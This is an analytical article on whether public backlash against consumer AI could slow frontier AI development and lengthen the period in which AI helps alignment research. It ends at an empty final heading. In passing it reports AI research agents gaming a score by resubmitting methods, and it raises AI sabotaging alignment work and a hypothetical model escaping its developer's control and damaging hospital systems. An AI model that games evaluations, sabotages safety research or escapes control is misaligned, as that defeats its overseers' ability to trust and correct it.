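# Public backlash against consumer AI and its effect on frontier development

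## The alignment window and two kinds of AI rule

Public backlash against artificial intelligence is organized or widespread hostility that draws a response from politicians, courts or companies. People object to software that screens job applicants, deepfakes (fabricated images or recordings of real people), chatbots that talk to children, the training of models on copyrighted work, and the data centers that house the computers. Most of these complaints are about AI that ordinary people encounter. The companies behind these products also build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time, which some researchers fear could soon cause a catastrophe. Some of these researchers hope to benefit from the backlash, although they did not start it and may not share the public's complaints.

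They hope to gain time for alignment research, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Katja Grace (2022) set out an early version of this hope in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. By slowing down, she meant a general loss of speed (as when funding declines), a shift of people and money from risky work to other work, or a halt to some category of work until there is good reason to think it safe. One route she listed was to persuade the world that AI is becoming seriously dangerous. She wrote that broad condemnation would "trickle into myriad decisions: job choices, lab policies, national laws".

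The reply to this hope is that complaints about chatbots will lead to rules about chatbots, while laboratories continue to train the most capable models and use them internally as before. Alignment researchers would then gain no time. To judge between the hope and the reply, we need to know which period is worth extending and which activities a given rule affects.

### What the window is

The alignment window is the period when AI is capable enough to help with alignment research but not yet capable enough to cause catastrophe.

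The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety*, calls much the same period a "sweet spot". He defines it as the time when frontier systems can radically improve safety, if people can get them to do that work, but cannot disempower humanity given the countermeasures in place. When the period ends therefore depends on countermeasures as well as capability, so better computer security or better monitoring of AI systems would delay it.

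Carlsmith cares about this period because AI labor speeds up whatever people apply it to. Developers will use it to build more capable AI, and if alignment research continues at human pace, it will fall behind. A month of delay inside the window can be used for AI-assisted safety work, whereas most of the work done during an earlier month of delay would rely on much weaker tools.

Carlsmith concedes that there may be no window at all, because any system good enough to transform alignment research might already be good enough to take over. The window may also pass too quickly to matter. Developers may fail to get useful work out of their systems during it, either because nobody can tell good alignment research from bad or because the systems sabotage it. Companies may also decline to spend much on the attempt. The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-standing AI safety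 nonprofit, rejected the whole approach as of early 2024, holding that humanity should enhance human intelligence before attempting technical alignment. Someone who agrees with them wants a very long delay and has little reason to care whether it comes before or after AI becomes useful.

### How far research automation had come by late 2026

Whether the window was open in late 2026 depends first on how much alignment research AI could do. The most direct evidence is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). Two of its three authors have ties to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In the study, teams of five AI agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to repair small open models. Each team worked on one of ten faults, such as deception, caving to a user's mistaken belief, or compliance with a disguised harmful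 request. Each agent read the literature and its teammates' results, wrote up a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip, received a score and then tried again, for up to 48 hours.

The researchers hid one further benchmark from the agents to check that improvements were real. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on this benchmark, and the methods the researchers selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods, giving each up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults the humans addressed, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas and the agents' figure is the best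 of roughly 150 scored attempts.

An early trial came closer to what alignment researchers would need, which is a weaker model that can help align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours building training data for an unfinished version of the more capable Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated behavior audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training.

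These results cover only faults that researchers already know how to score. Chen and colleagues say that their results may not carry over to open-ended research in which human judgment is the only check. They add that harder faults may show up only in tasks lasting days. Each experiment would then take longer, and alignment might improve more slowly than capability. Their monitor flagged cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly cases in which agents resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance. On this evidence, the window seems to have opened for alignment problems that can be measured well. It may still have been closed for others, such as finding information that a model has learned but leaves out of its answers.

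How quickly the alignment window closes depends on research automation, the use of AI systems to build better ones. In September 2026, Anthropic published a measure of this automation, the R&D Automation Index, which uses a six-step scale from the research group Epoch AI. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that AI at level 3 "collaborates", doing large chunks of work under close human direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises, and at level 5 no human takes part. By Anthropic's count, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

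These are Anthropic's own figures. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, had Claude investigate how staff carried them out, and had a separate Claude model assign the levels. There is reason for some caution about Anthropic's internal evidence on this subject, because METR (2026), a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the company's February risk report in May and concluded that a staff survey in it gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. The share of tasks Claude leads also doesn't measure the rate of progress, since Claude could lead a quarter of the tasks and speed up the work as a whole very little if the remaining tasks were the slow ones.

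METR later looked at the rate itself. Its researchers worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and interviewed staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's in-house index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the total computation used to train a model) did not explain the change. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with high uncertainty. METR widened its range to 1.3 to 3 times because of doubts about the index, which leans toward tasks that are easy to check. It gave almost no weight to informal polls in which employees called themselves about 12 times as productive.

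Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions by saying that the details would help others go faster. He also said that AI is speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. The best available estimate seems to be a speed-up of about two times, mostly from AI that assists human researchers, but it rests more on METR's judgment than on evidence readers can inspect.

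### How delay changes the length of the window

The length of the window follows from a short calculation. One common measure of capability is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so it is natural to count progress in doublings:

window length = number of doublings between opening and close × months per doubling

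The number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the closing horizon to the opening horizon. Suppose, for illustration, that AI becomes useful for alignment research at 16-hour tasks and catastrophically dangerous at 1,024-hour tasks, about half a year of full-time work. Nobody has established either threshold. Going from 16 hours to 1,024 takes six doublings, so the window lasts 24 months if each doubling takes four months and 30 months if each takes five.

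The length of the window depends more on how fast time horizons double than on the exact thresholds. If danger arrives at 2,048 hours instead of 1,024, the window grows by one doubling, or four months. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's measurements, contrasts an older estimate of one doubling every seven months with about 3.5 months for recent models. Over six doublings, those rates give windows of 42 and 21 months.

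The effect of a delay depends on when it happens. The table counts time from when the horizon is two hours, three doublings before the window opens. It assumes the horizon doubles every four months unless a row lists a different rate.

| Illustrative case | Window opens (month) | Window closes (month) | Length (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 12 | 36 | 24 |
| Six-month halt before the opening | 18 | 42 | 24 |
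| Five months per doubling before the opening only | 15 | 39 | 24 |
| Six-month halt inside the window | 12 | 42 | 30 |
| Five months per doubling inside the window only | 12 | 42 | 30 |

A delay before the window opens moves its opening and close by the same amount, so its length doesn't change. A delay after it opens moves only the close, which makes the window longer. The table assumes that progress resumes at its old pace after a halt; a developer that caught up would shorten the delay. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, cites METR's finding that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours. By the invented thresholds above, the window was therefore open by mid-2026, and any slowdown of frontier work after that would have lengthened it.

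Early delay still has some value. Human researchers can use the extra months, though with weaker tools. Carlsmith adds that people may not have a fixed amount of restraint to save for the right moment, since early efforts give them practice at coordinating and make later efforts easier. He thinks a plan to race to the edge of danger and brake at the last second deserves suspicion. The table leaves out these benefits of early delay.

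It also assumes a steady pace, which METR's findings put in doubt. If the first three doublings in the window took four months each and the last three took two, the window would last 18 months instead of 24. Research automation could speed up progress in this way and cancel out months gained by a slowdown.

Extra months help only if alignment research continues during them. Suppose a company stops training for six months and also bars its staff from using its most capable models. The window then lasts 30 months, but researchers can do AI-assisted alignment work at full strength for only 24 of them. If the company stops training new models but lets its researchers keep using the existing ones, they can do that work for all 30 months. OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026, and how much that helped alignment depends on whether its researchers could keep using its most capable models.

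The share of the company's effort that goes to safety also matters. Anthropic said that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development in a sample week of July 2026, and about 12% where AI was driving the research, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. If total computing power stays constant, 24 months at 12% provides as much computation for safety as 48 months at 6%. This comparison is crude, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others and because, as Anthropic cautions, safety research often needs little computing power. But it suggests that moving resources to safety could help alignment as much as a fairly long delay.

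### Product rules, frontier rules and internal use

Backlash can lengthen the window only if it slows the growth of frontier capability without slowing alignment research. Whether it does depends largely on what triggers the legal duties it leads to.

A product rule is a legal duty that applies when a company sells an AI system to people, uses it on them or shows it to them. An example would be a state child-safety law that requires chatbot operators to protect young users. A company with no chatbot on the market would have no duties under that law, however capable its internal models are. A frontier rule is a legal duty on the makers of the most capable models that covers training, testing or internal use, whether or not the model is for sale. California's SB 53 is an example. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, groups it with laws in New York and Illinois as transparency legislation,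 which requires developers to describe their safety practices publicly.

Companies make much the same distinction when they lobby. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, proposes federal requirements for frontier developers and would leave states free to regulate matters those requirements don't cover, including child safety and consumer protection. Anthropic has an obvious stake in where the line is drawn. Still, the proposal shows that a legislature can pass many rules of one kind without acting on the other.

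Internal use is a developer's use of its own models inside the company, including unreleased ones. By August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, Raj reports. The models behind the acceleration that METR measured were also unreleased. The Indian Express lists three, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October 2026. Leaving out unreleased models makes progress look slower. Anthropic had earlier estimated its speed-up at 1.7 times, and METR's figure was higher because it included models that the public had not seen, according to Infobae.

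Product rules mostly miss this internal use because it involves no sale and no member of the public. If a new law led a company to withdraw a chatbot, its engineers could keep using the same model to write training code for the next one. Frontier rules can cover internal use, but only if their drafters include it. A duty that begins at release leaves out the months when only the developer uses the model, and a duty to publish safety practices may cover those months without limiting what the developer does. Both ends of the alignment window depend on the best model that exists, whether or not it is on sale, so a rule that delays a release may leave the window unchanged.

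Automated alignment research is a form of internal use, so a blanket ban on internal use would cover it along with the agents that make the next model more capable. The ban would apply to the agents that Chen and colleagues ran and to the trial in which Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished Opus 4.8. A frontier rule meant to allow more time for alignment would have to distinguish alignment research from capabilities work, which may be hard when the same model does both on the same platform.

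## The case that backlash leaves frontier work untouched

People who doubt that public anger will win time for alignment research can put their case in five steps:

1. People react to harms they can see, such as a chatbot that hurts a child or a data center that strains the local power grid.
2. Legislators respond with rules about those harms.
3. The rules apply when a company sells an AI system or when somebody uses it.
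4. Companies train models, and use them for research, before selling them.
5. Frontier capability therefore grows as fast as it would have anyway, and the alignment window is no longer.

No single author makes this whole argument. It combines claims from several writers, some of whom might not accept the conclusion. The policy analyst Anton Leicht defends the claims about how voters and legislators react. The columnist Matthew Yglesias makes a narrower claim about opponents of data centers. Anthony Downs and Pepper Culpepper developed their general theories of public attention and lobbying without AI in mind. Steven Koonin distinguishes rules on using AI from rules on developing it. Hardly anyone disputes the premise that a company trains a model before selling it.

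The first four steps concern only law. They support the conclusion only if anger cannot slow frontier work in other ways, such as by cutting revenue or blocking data centers. A defender of the argument has to show that separately.

### What the public is angry about

An issue's salience is how much it affects the way people vote or act, as distinct from what they think of it. Many advocates of AI regulation expect politicians to pay more attention to voters' views on AI policy as AI becomes more salient. In *Seductive Salience*, Anton Leicht expects voters to bring their existing grievances to AI. Once people worry that AI will take jobs, he expects them to blame it for unemployment from any cause. He also expects politicians to look for a version of the issue that fits their existing message. His examples include Senator Bernie Sanders, a longtime critic of corporations who came to advocate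 pausing AI, and Senator Josh Hawley, a critic of big technology companies who turned against the AI laboratories.

On this account, how angry people get depends on how well a story links AI to an older complaint and how upset they are about that complaint. Neither has much to do with how dangerous the models are. The risks that worry Leicht most, such as misuse in cyberattacks and biology, may cause little visible harm until something goes badly wrong. He also observes that many mainstream critics think AI is a scam, and such people seem unlikely to demand rules about its growing power.

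Leicht's 2025 essay *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* applied similar reasoning to activism. He wrote that arguments about losing control of AI had received plenty of publicity without becoming a political platform, so a mass movement would have to recruit people worried about jobs, the environment or inequality. Those concerns would gradually become its focus. Road-safety campaigners can count deaths, which lets them move from seat belts to speed limits without losing sight of their goal, but nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. The movement's demands would also go out of date. If a movement had formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, its central demand would have been unworkable by 2025.

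Sanders is also the most direct counterexample. His hostility to corporations led him and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to take up the case for AI safety and propose a bill. Leicht replies that the bill is ineffective and has almost no chance of passing, and that even its would-be supporters defend it mainly as a way to send a message. He may be right about this bill, but he also argues more broadly that public attention makes policy volatile, and a volatile process could produce a rule that slows frontier training or one that doesn't affect it. His essays better support the view that anger is an unreliable way to gain time than the view that it won't affect the laboratories.

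In *I'm not convinced the "A.I. backlash" is real* (February 2026), Yglesias doubted that there is much anger at AI and disputed the widespread expectation of a massive political backlash, which several AI executives had shared with him in private. He attributed opposition to data centers to worry about local impacts. If he is right, a developer could satisfy opponents by moving the building or paying for its electricity, and they would not object to the training inside it.

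Polling from June 2026 suggests otherwise. Only a small fraction of data-center opponents live near one, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026), which reported findings by Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises leading AI laboratories. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) describes the local fights as a proxy for anxiety about jobs and daily life. This weakens Yglesias's argument more than the larger one, because concerns about jobs and daily life are still about how people use AI. Some opponents, however, are worried about frontier development. Spotlight PA (2026) lists existential fear of AI among the reasons people join local fights, alongside light pollution and greenhouse gases. Whatever the opponents' motives, blocking a data center prevents it from being used to train models.

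### Why legislators regulate the harms people see

The content of a crackdown depends on the harm that prompts it, as Leicht told Pethokoukis in *The political economy of AI* (2025). Job losses might lead to limits on commercial deployment, while misuse might lead to liability or extensive oversight before deployment. Such oversight is fairly close to a rule on frontier development, so this prediction supports the case that backlash leaves frontier work untouched only as long as the public's main complaint is something like jobs.

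*Up and down with ecology* (Downs, 1972) offers a reason to expect quick rules on familiar problems. It describes an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. In the first, experts or interest groups may be alarmed about a problem that the public ignores. In the second, a dramatic event alarms the public, which is confident that government can fix the problem soon. In the third, people learn how much a solution would cost and that it would require sacrifices from large groups that benefit from the present arrangement. In the fourth, interest declines as people become discouraged, threatened or bored, and another issue takes over. In the fifth, the problem gets only occasional attention, though institutions created at the peak of interest usually survive.

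This leaves little time for lawmaking. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), a test of the theory, found that government organizational activity peaks during or just after the peak of public concern. A legislature with so little time will probably favor remedies that are ready and require little sacrifice from most voters. A ban on sexual deepfakes meets both conditions. A law that slowed frontier training would require people to give up products and growth that AI companies have promised, and Downs thought that kind of sacrifice would end the public's enthusiasm.

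Downs thought the problems that go through the cycle usually harm a minority, often less than 15% of the population, and arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority. They also lack, or have lost, any intrinsic excitement. Deepfakes and harmful chatbots fit the first two conditions well, but job losses across much of the workforce would not, and they might hold the public's attention for years.

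The obvious objection is the environment, which was Downs's own example. *Environment an enduring concern*, a review in Resources of a decade of polling, concluded that support for environmental protection was no "flash in the pan", even though people had largely stopped mentioning pollution when pollsters asked them to name the biggest problems. People can go on wanting a rule after they stop thinking about it much. A defender of the argument can reply that lasting support and surviving institutions preserve whatever purpose legislators chose when public concern peaked, so an office set up to police chatbots would probably go on doing that.

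Culpepper (2011), in *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, examines who writes the rules when voters are not paying attention. He studied the rules on corporate control, including hostile takeovers, in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Few voters followed the subject, and organized managers largely made the rules, relying more on lobbying and on legislators' deference to their expertise than on campaign donations. Voters did notice executive pay, an example of what he calls noisy politics. He sums up his finding as "business power goes down as political salience goes up" in the closing chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*.

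Morgan and Ibsen (2021) note in *Quiet Politics and the power of business* that technical difficulty helps business in these quiet disputes, because governments need companies to explain the subject. Much of frontier regulation seems to fit this description. Few voters have a view on how a law should count training compute or define internal use, though many have one on chatbots that talk to children. Developers also know far more than legislators about training compute and internal use. Together, the two theories suggest that legislatures will write demanding product rules and mild frontier rules.

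Culpepper himself is more hopeful about AI. In *Pepper Culpepper Says Good Populism Can Save Democracy* (2026), an episode of the podcast Democracy Paradox, he said that the public wants guardrails while the elite wants to "let it rip", and that a scandal could force action. His examples were job losses, damage to retirement savings and an attack that shuts down hospitals. He thought such an event could have a much greater effect than any corporate scandal he has studied.

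Those studies suggest how a technical subject can attract public attention. In Grossmann's (2026) interview *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*, Culpepper and his co-author Taeku Lee described the Senate's 2010 hearings on the bank Goldman Sachs. Senator Carl Levin's staff read about two million of the bank's emails and found employees disparaging the mortgage-based investments they were selling to clients. Voters did not need to understand investment banking to be angry about that. Culpepper said that Republican opposition to the Dodd-Frank financial reform collapsed within days, and that the law became tougher on banks that trade for their own profit.

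Culpepper and Lee also ran survey experiments using published news stories about real scandals. People who read the stories became more supportive of regulating corporations. To Lee's surprise, stories that featured victims raised support about as much as stories that only described what the company had done. This weakens the claim that people react only to visible harm. A laboratory's reckless internal conduct might therefore anger them even if nobody had yet been hurt.

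Public anger doesn't supply the details of a law, so somebody has to have a proposal ready. The European Parliament was already considering a privacy bill when Edward Snowden revealed American surveillance in 2013. Lobbyists had been weakening the bill, but it became one of the world's strictest privacy laws. The United States had no bill ready and still has no comparable law. The fraud at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX shows that even a clear villain may not be enough to unite the public behind a demand. Over 70% of survey respondents said they knew little about cryptocurrency. Left-leaning outlets blamed weak regulation for the fraud and right-leaning outlets blamed the founder's morals, so no common demand emerged. Coverage of an accident at an AI laboratory could easily split in the same way.

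Companies also weaken reforms over time. In 2018, eight years after Dodd-Frank passed, Congress exempted more banks from parts of it, including Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023. This objection is weaker for frontier AI than for banking. The alignment window in the earlier illustration lasts about two years, so a frontier rule that companies took eight years to weaken would last long enough.

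The theory of quiet politics also creates some difficulty for Leicht, who wants to keep frontier safety out of the public eye so that experts can work out precise rules. Culpepper found that companies do best on issues the public isn't watching. Leicht answers that supporters of regulation are now well funded and have access to policymakers, and that companies have reason to compromise early because an angry public would impose something worse. California's 2018 privacy law gives some support to the second point. According to Grossmann's interview, legislators passed it because the property developer Alastair Mactaggart was about to put his own version to the voters. If AI companies reason the same way, backlash could lead to frontier rules while most voters are still thinking about chatbots.

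### Rules on sale and the work that precedes it

Even a legislature that passes many AI laws may not regulate training. In a paper for the Hoover Institution, Koonin describes regulating the use of AI in areas such as hiring, lending and medical diagnosis as feasible and already under way. He treats the development of more capable systems as a separate problem with its own structural challenges.

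Legislators could still choose to regulate developers directly. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a regime that would apply to companies once their annual spending on AI research or computing reached a set amount. It could cover activities unrelated to a particular model's properties, such as how a company guards its algorithmic secrets or watches for insiders sabotaging its safety systems. Step 3 therefore describes a habit of legislators rather than a legal limit. The reply is that angry voters aren't given a reason to ask for a frontier rule just because a good design for one exists.

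The European Union's AI Act is harder to dismiss because it has some rules on powerful models as well as many on particular uses. According to Leicht's *A Moving Target*, lawmakers added provisions on general-purpose models at the last minute, including compute thresholds and duties that apply before deployment. Leicht argues that these provisions aged badly. Developers began to get more of their gains by using extra computation when a model answers, and to release models in smaller steps, so thresholds based on initial training became burdensome and confusing. He thinks the thresholds in SB 1047, a California bill that failed in 2024, would have had similar trouble. His account supports a weaker version of the argument, that when a backlash does produce frontier rules, they may miss much of what drives progress.

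Step 4 is true of any one model but less clearly true of a company, which sells its current model while training the next. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026) suggests that labs may regret ignoring consumer hostility when they go public and have to turn people who dislike AI into customers. A defender can answer that businesses and investors will pay for research anyway, but the fact that each model is trained before it is sold doesn't show that they will.

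### Whether misdirected backlash shortens the window

In a stronger version of the argument, backlash against products shortens the window, partly because it uses up political attention. The public has a finite attention span, as Culpepper (2021) writes in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, so voters are likely to influence policy on only a few issues. A legislature that spends its year on chatbots may not get to the internal use of frontier models, and by the following year the public may have moved on.

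People on the other side of the debate have made the opposite complaint. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* argues that concern about existential risk in 2023 often eclipsed the harms that companies' control of AI was already causing. Both camps may be right that attention is scarce, but they have also helped each other. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strike a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. Leicht describes the moratorium's opponents as Nashville artists and people worried about catastrophe, united by little more than their dislike of it. Their success left states free to regulate frontier developers as well as chatbots. He adds that the coalition began to divide over what to do instead, which suggests that broad anger is more useful for blocking a law than for writing one.

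Leicht also sees some value in narrower campaigns. In his essay on movements, he praises Encode, a youth advocacy group that has worked on legislation against child sexual abuse material, and argues that groups organized around labor or copyright can lend political strength to AI safety organizations. If he is right, attention to AI products gives at least some help to people who want rules on frontier development.

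Product rules may also let politicians claim to have acted. Leicht writes that much AI policy answers the public's wish for regulation without making AI safer, and that a vague movement makes it easier for politicians to choose such policies. City Journal reports that the White House has asked Congress to override much state AI law and encouraged it to act on child protection and copyright. A politician could follow that plan and still present voters with new AI rules.

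A first law doesn't always satisfy people, though. After companies tried to weaken California's 2018 privacy law, Mactaggart wrote a stricter one that legislators could amend only to strengthen, and about 56% of voters approved it in 2020. But other states then passed much weaker laws, as Culpepper told Grossmann. Amazon wrote Virginia's and gave it to a legislator. Legislators in those states could say they had protected privacy, and the companies had made California's law less likely to become the national standard.

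When legislators turn their attention to chatbots and get easy credit for it, alignment researchers have less time only if those legislators would otherwise have slowed frontier work. If no law to slow it had a chance of passing, the researchers lose nothing.

The remaining reason is that backlash leads companies to keep their best models for internal use, which could shorten the window outright. Leicht warns that confining advanced models to internal use can look like a victory for safety and still be counterproductive. In *Seductive Salience* he adds that most heavy-handed frontier regulation would quickly push deployment into the laboratories and reduce democratic influence over what follows. That second warning is about frontier rules, and it extends to rules on hiring software or chatbots only if they would cost a company enough to make it withhold a general-purpose model it could otherwise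 sell.

If they did, chips that had been used to answer customers' questions could be used for research experiments, and engineers who had been building products could work on the next model. If the extra resources cut each doubling from four months to three and a half, the 24-month window in the earlier illustration would shrink to 21 months. But customers help pay for the chips, so a company that gave up sales might do more research for a while and then have to buy less computing power. If that lengthened each doubling to four and a half months, the window would grow to 27 months.

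If a company used its best models internally without releasing them, its own alignment researchers could still study them. Researchers at universities and nonprofits would have to work with older models, and could not easily check what the company reported about the new ones.

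## The case that backlash reaches frontier work

People who expect anger about AI products to slow frontier development describe three ways this could happen. A shocking accident may turn the anger toward the models behind the products. Rules on products may create agencies, reporting duties and expertise that governments later apply to frontier models. Hostility may also raise AI companies' costs, leaving them with less money and fewer people for research. The third way doesn't require a well-aimed law, so most of the five-step argument doesn't apply to it.

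### How an accident could redirect anger

In political science, a focusing event is a sudden, rare and harmful event that moves a problem up the political agenda. The idea comes from John Kingdon, whose theory separates recognizing a problem from searching for solutions. In his theory, an issue can become a policy problem through public feedback on existing programs or through a major event, according to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026).

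Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* examined the politics that followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland 1998) found that most focusing events change which issues dominate debate in their field. They can also lead interest groups to mobilize, often in competition to expand or contain the issue. In a later paper, Birkland argued that Kingdon's original concept of a focusing event was too broad and examined a narrower one limited to sudden, unpredictable events. A gradual loss of jobs to AI would not fit the narrower concept, even if it made people very angry.

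Suppose that a model escaped its developer's control and damaged a hospital's computers. Safety organizations would try to make the accident an issue about all frontier models, while the developer would try to limit it to one badly run test. Birkland's findings give some reason to expect legislators to discuss frontier models after such an accident, but less reason to expect any particular law. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* cautions that the effects of focusing events vary over time and across policy fields.

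Trevor Klee was much more confident about the result. He was entering a contest run by the FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker that put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043 at 20%. AGI is usually taken to mean AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. For the sake of the contest, Klee argued for 2%. He expected an AI of intermediate ability to cause a widely publicized mishap, after which regulation would delay AGI by decades. He compared this to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which killed nobody but preceded a long halt in the building of new American reactors.

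Klee describes four ways a harmful use of AI could lead to rules on its development:

- A politician uses AI to spread propaganda through fake websites and accounts. Congress then makes suppliers of large datasets verify their customers' identities and check how they use the data.
- A school's AI security system refuses to lift a lockdown during a shooting. Parents demand a human override, and the government extends the requirement to all AI.
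- An AI political commentator incites a deadly riot. Its victims can sue the company that made the underlying language model as well as the commentator's creator.
- A drug cartel uses AI to invent new forms of methamphetamine. The Drug Enforcement Administration claims authority over all AI and restricts some kinds of development.

These rules would affect frontier work to very different degrees. The drug agency's restrictions would apply before a company sold anything, while liability for what a model tells the public would not apply to a model kept for internal use. Klee thought the dataset rules would leave only universities and big corporations in the field, and that both would be too heavily regulated internally to produce AGI soon. That assumption now looks wrong, since big companies do much of the frontier work and could afford to satisfy their data suppliers' checks.

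Klee doesn't explain why legislators would choose the broad rule over a narrow one in each case. *The AGI Awakeness Valley of Doom*, an essay on how AI development might slow, says more about this, arguing that an accident has to make people see increasingly advanced AI as the danger if it is to slow development. If they blame terrorists, China or careless installation, the accident could speed up development, because companies and officials could argue that the country needs better AI to defend itself. In Klee's cartel story, for example, people could easily blame the cartel instead of AI.

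According to the essay, the accident need not be good evidence of existential risk, since public reactions to nuclear disasters have often been out of proportion to the danger. The explanation that takes hold in the following days and weeks matters more, and it depends partly on what people already believe about AI. Earlier anger about chatbots or jobs could therefore play a role, because people who already distrust AI companies may be less willing to accept that an accident was a one-off.

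### How product rules could lead to frontier rules

To enforce a law on chatbots or hiring software, the government hires people who understand AI. Companies begin to test their systems and report the results, and legislators become familiar with the subject. If legislators later worry about frontier models, they can extend an existing agency's powers instead of creating a new agency. On this view, Downs's point about surviving institutions is encouraging, because a chatbot regulator would still have staff and legal powers when legislators wanted to give it other work.

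In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, written just after President Biden issued an executive order on AI safety, Barnett (2023) expected rules to become stricter and broader as more powerful systems spread and people became more afraid of losing control of them. He gave a 60–90% chance that the United States would adopt sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models before 2035. These might include testing a model in a simulated environment or using a second model as a lie detector. He was optimistic because he thought capabilities would improve gradually and visibly, which would give officials time to study failures and consult experts.

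A reader's reply to *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* cited China as support. China regulated recommendation algorithms and deepfakes before it adopted rules on generative AI in 2023. The 2023 rules required companies to evaluate their training data and to red-team their models, which means trying to make them misbehave. Concern about AI catastrophe was less influential in China than in the West, so the reader concluded that governments may arrive at such testing by common sense. But the reader also noted that China's testing standard didn't focus on catastrophic risks. The order of the rules also doesn't show that the earlier ones made the later ones easier to pass.

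Governments can also build expertise on frontier models without regulating products first. Britain's AI Security Institute recruited researchers from leading laboratories to test models, and Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits this success to advocates who worked inside government. The same article reports that the Trump administration rescinded Biden's order and that the European Union was preparing to weaken and delay its AI Act. Barnett had seen the order as a clear sign that society would address AI seriously, so its repeal is evidence against a steady trend toward stricter rules.

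Barnett's forecast may also allow too much time. In the earlier illustration, the alignment window opened by mid-2026 and lasts about two years. If that is roughly right, rules on deception adopted in 2034 would fit his prediction but come too late to lengthen the window. Product rules can help only if governments learn from them and extend them within a few years.

Barnett himself did not want a public campaign. He thought substantial regulation was coming anyway, so he worried more about its quality. As a warning, he cited a 1998 American copyright law that banned people from bypassing digital locks, even when they weren't copying anything illegally, and that may have discouraged research on cryptography. Some readers objected that the policies he found encouraging did not "just happen" but took hard work by people concerned about AI safety. Another reader, Harrison Durland, worried that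 governments would delay or dilute their plans, or divert them to less catastrophic risks. His worry about diversion is close to the case that backlash leaves frontier work untouched.

### Whether a broader movement would help

The arguments about accidents and stepping stones both depend on somebody connecting everyday complaints to frontier development. Transformer's 2026 article *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that AI safety advocates should do this deliberately. In March 2026, a protest outside Anthropic's office against the AI race drew at most a couple of hundred people. The article argues that many more would protest over jobs, surveillance, children or data centers, and that these concerns share a cause with existential risk, namely companies gaining power without public accountability.

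Alex McCoy, who works for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that Congress will act on AI one way or another and that organized groups will shape what it does. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that explains AI risk to the public, wants to "make unsafe AI bad for business". Their plan relies on customers, workers, investors and voters, who have more direct influence over a company than researchers who publish alignment papers do.

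Leicht's objection, that extinction risk would get lost among the movement's other demands, applies here too. The article answers that existential risk already came last among the public's AI concerns in a 2025 poll, so its advocates have little to lose by joining a coalition. This is a fair answer if the alternative is mass politics that ignores existential risk, but less convincing if it is the quiet expert lobbying that Leicht prefers.

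*Bridging the Gap* (2021) argues that people worried about present harms and people worried about long-term risks could support the same AI policies for different reasons. However, the laws it attributes to public shocks include one on AI in video job interviews and a California law that requires bots to identify themselves, neither of which has much to do with training models. To affect frontier work, a coalition would have to agree on a demand that covers training.

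AI's critics may struggle to find a shared demand. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest movements, told Transformer that climate groups use very different tactics but share the goal of limiting warming. Hollywood writers, neighbors of data centers and AI safety researchers have no comparable shared goal. The leader of PauseAI UK takes hope from the British campaign against the slave trade, which combined popular support with work inside Parliament. That campaign took two decades to win its first major law, and AI safety advocates may have much less time.

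### How stigma and smaller costs could slow research

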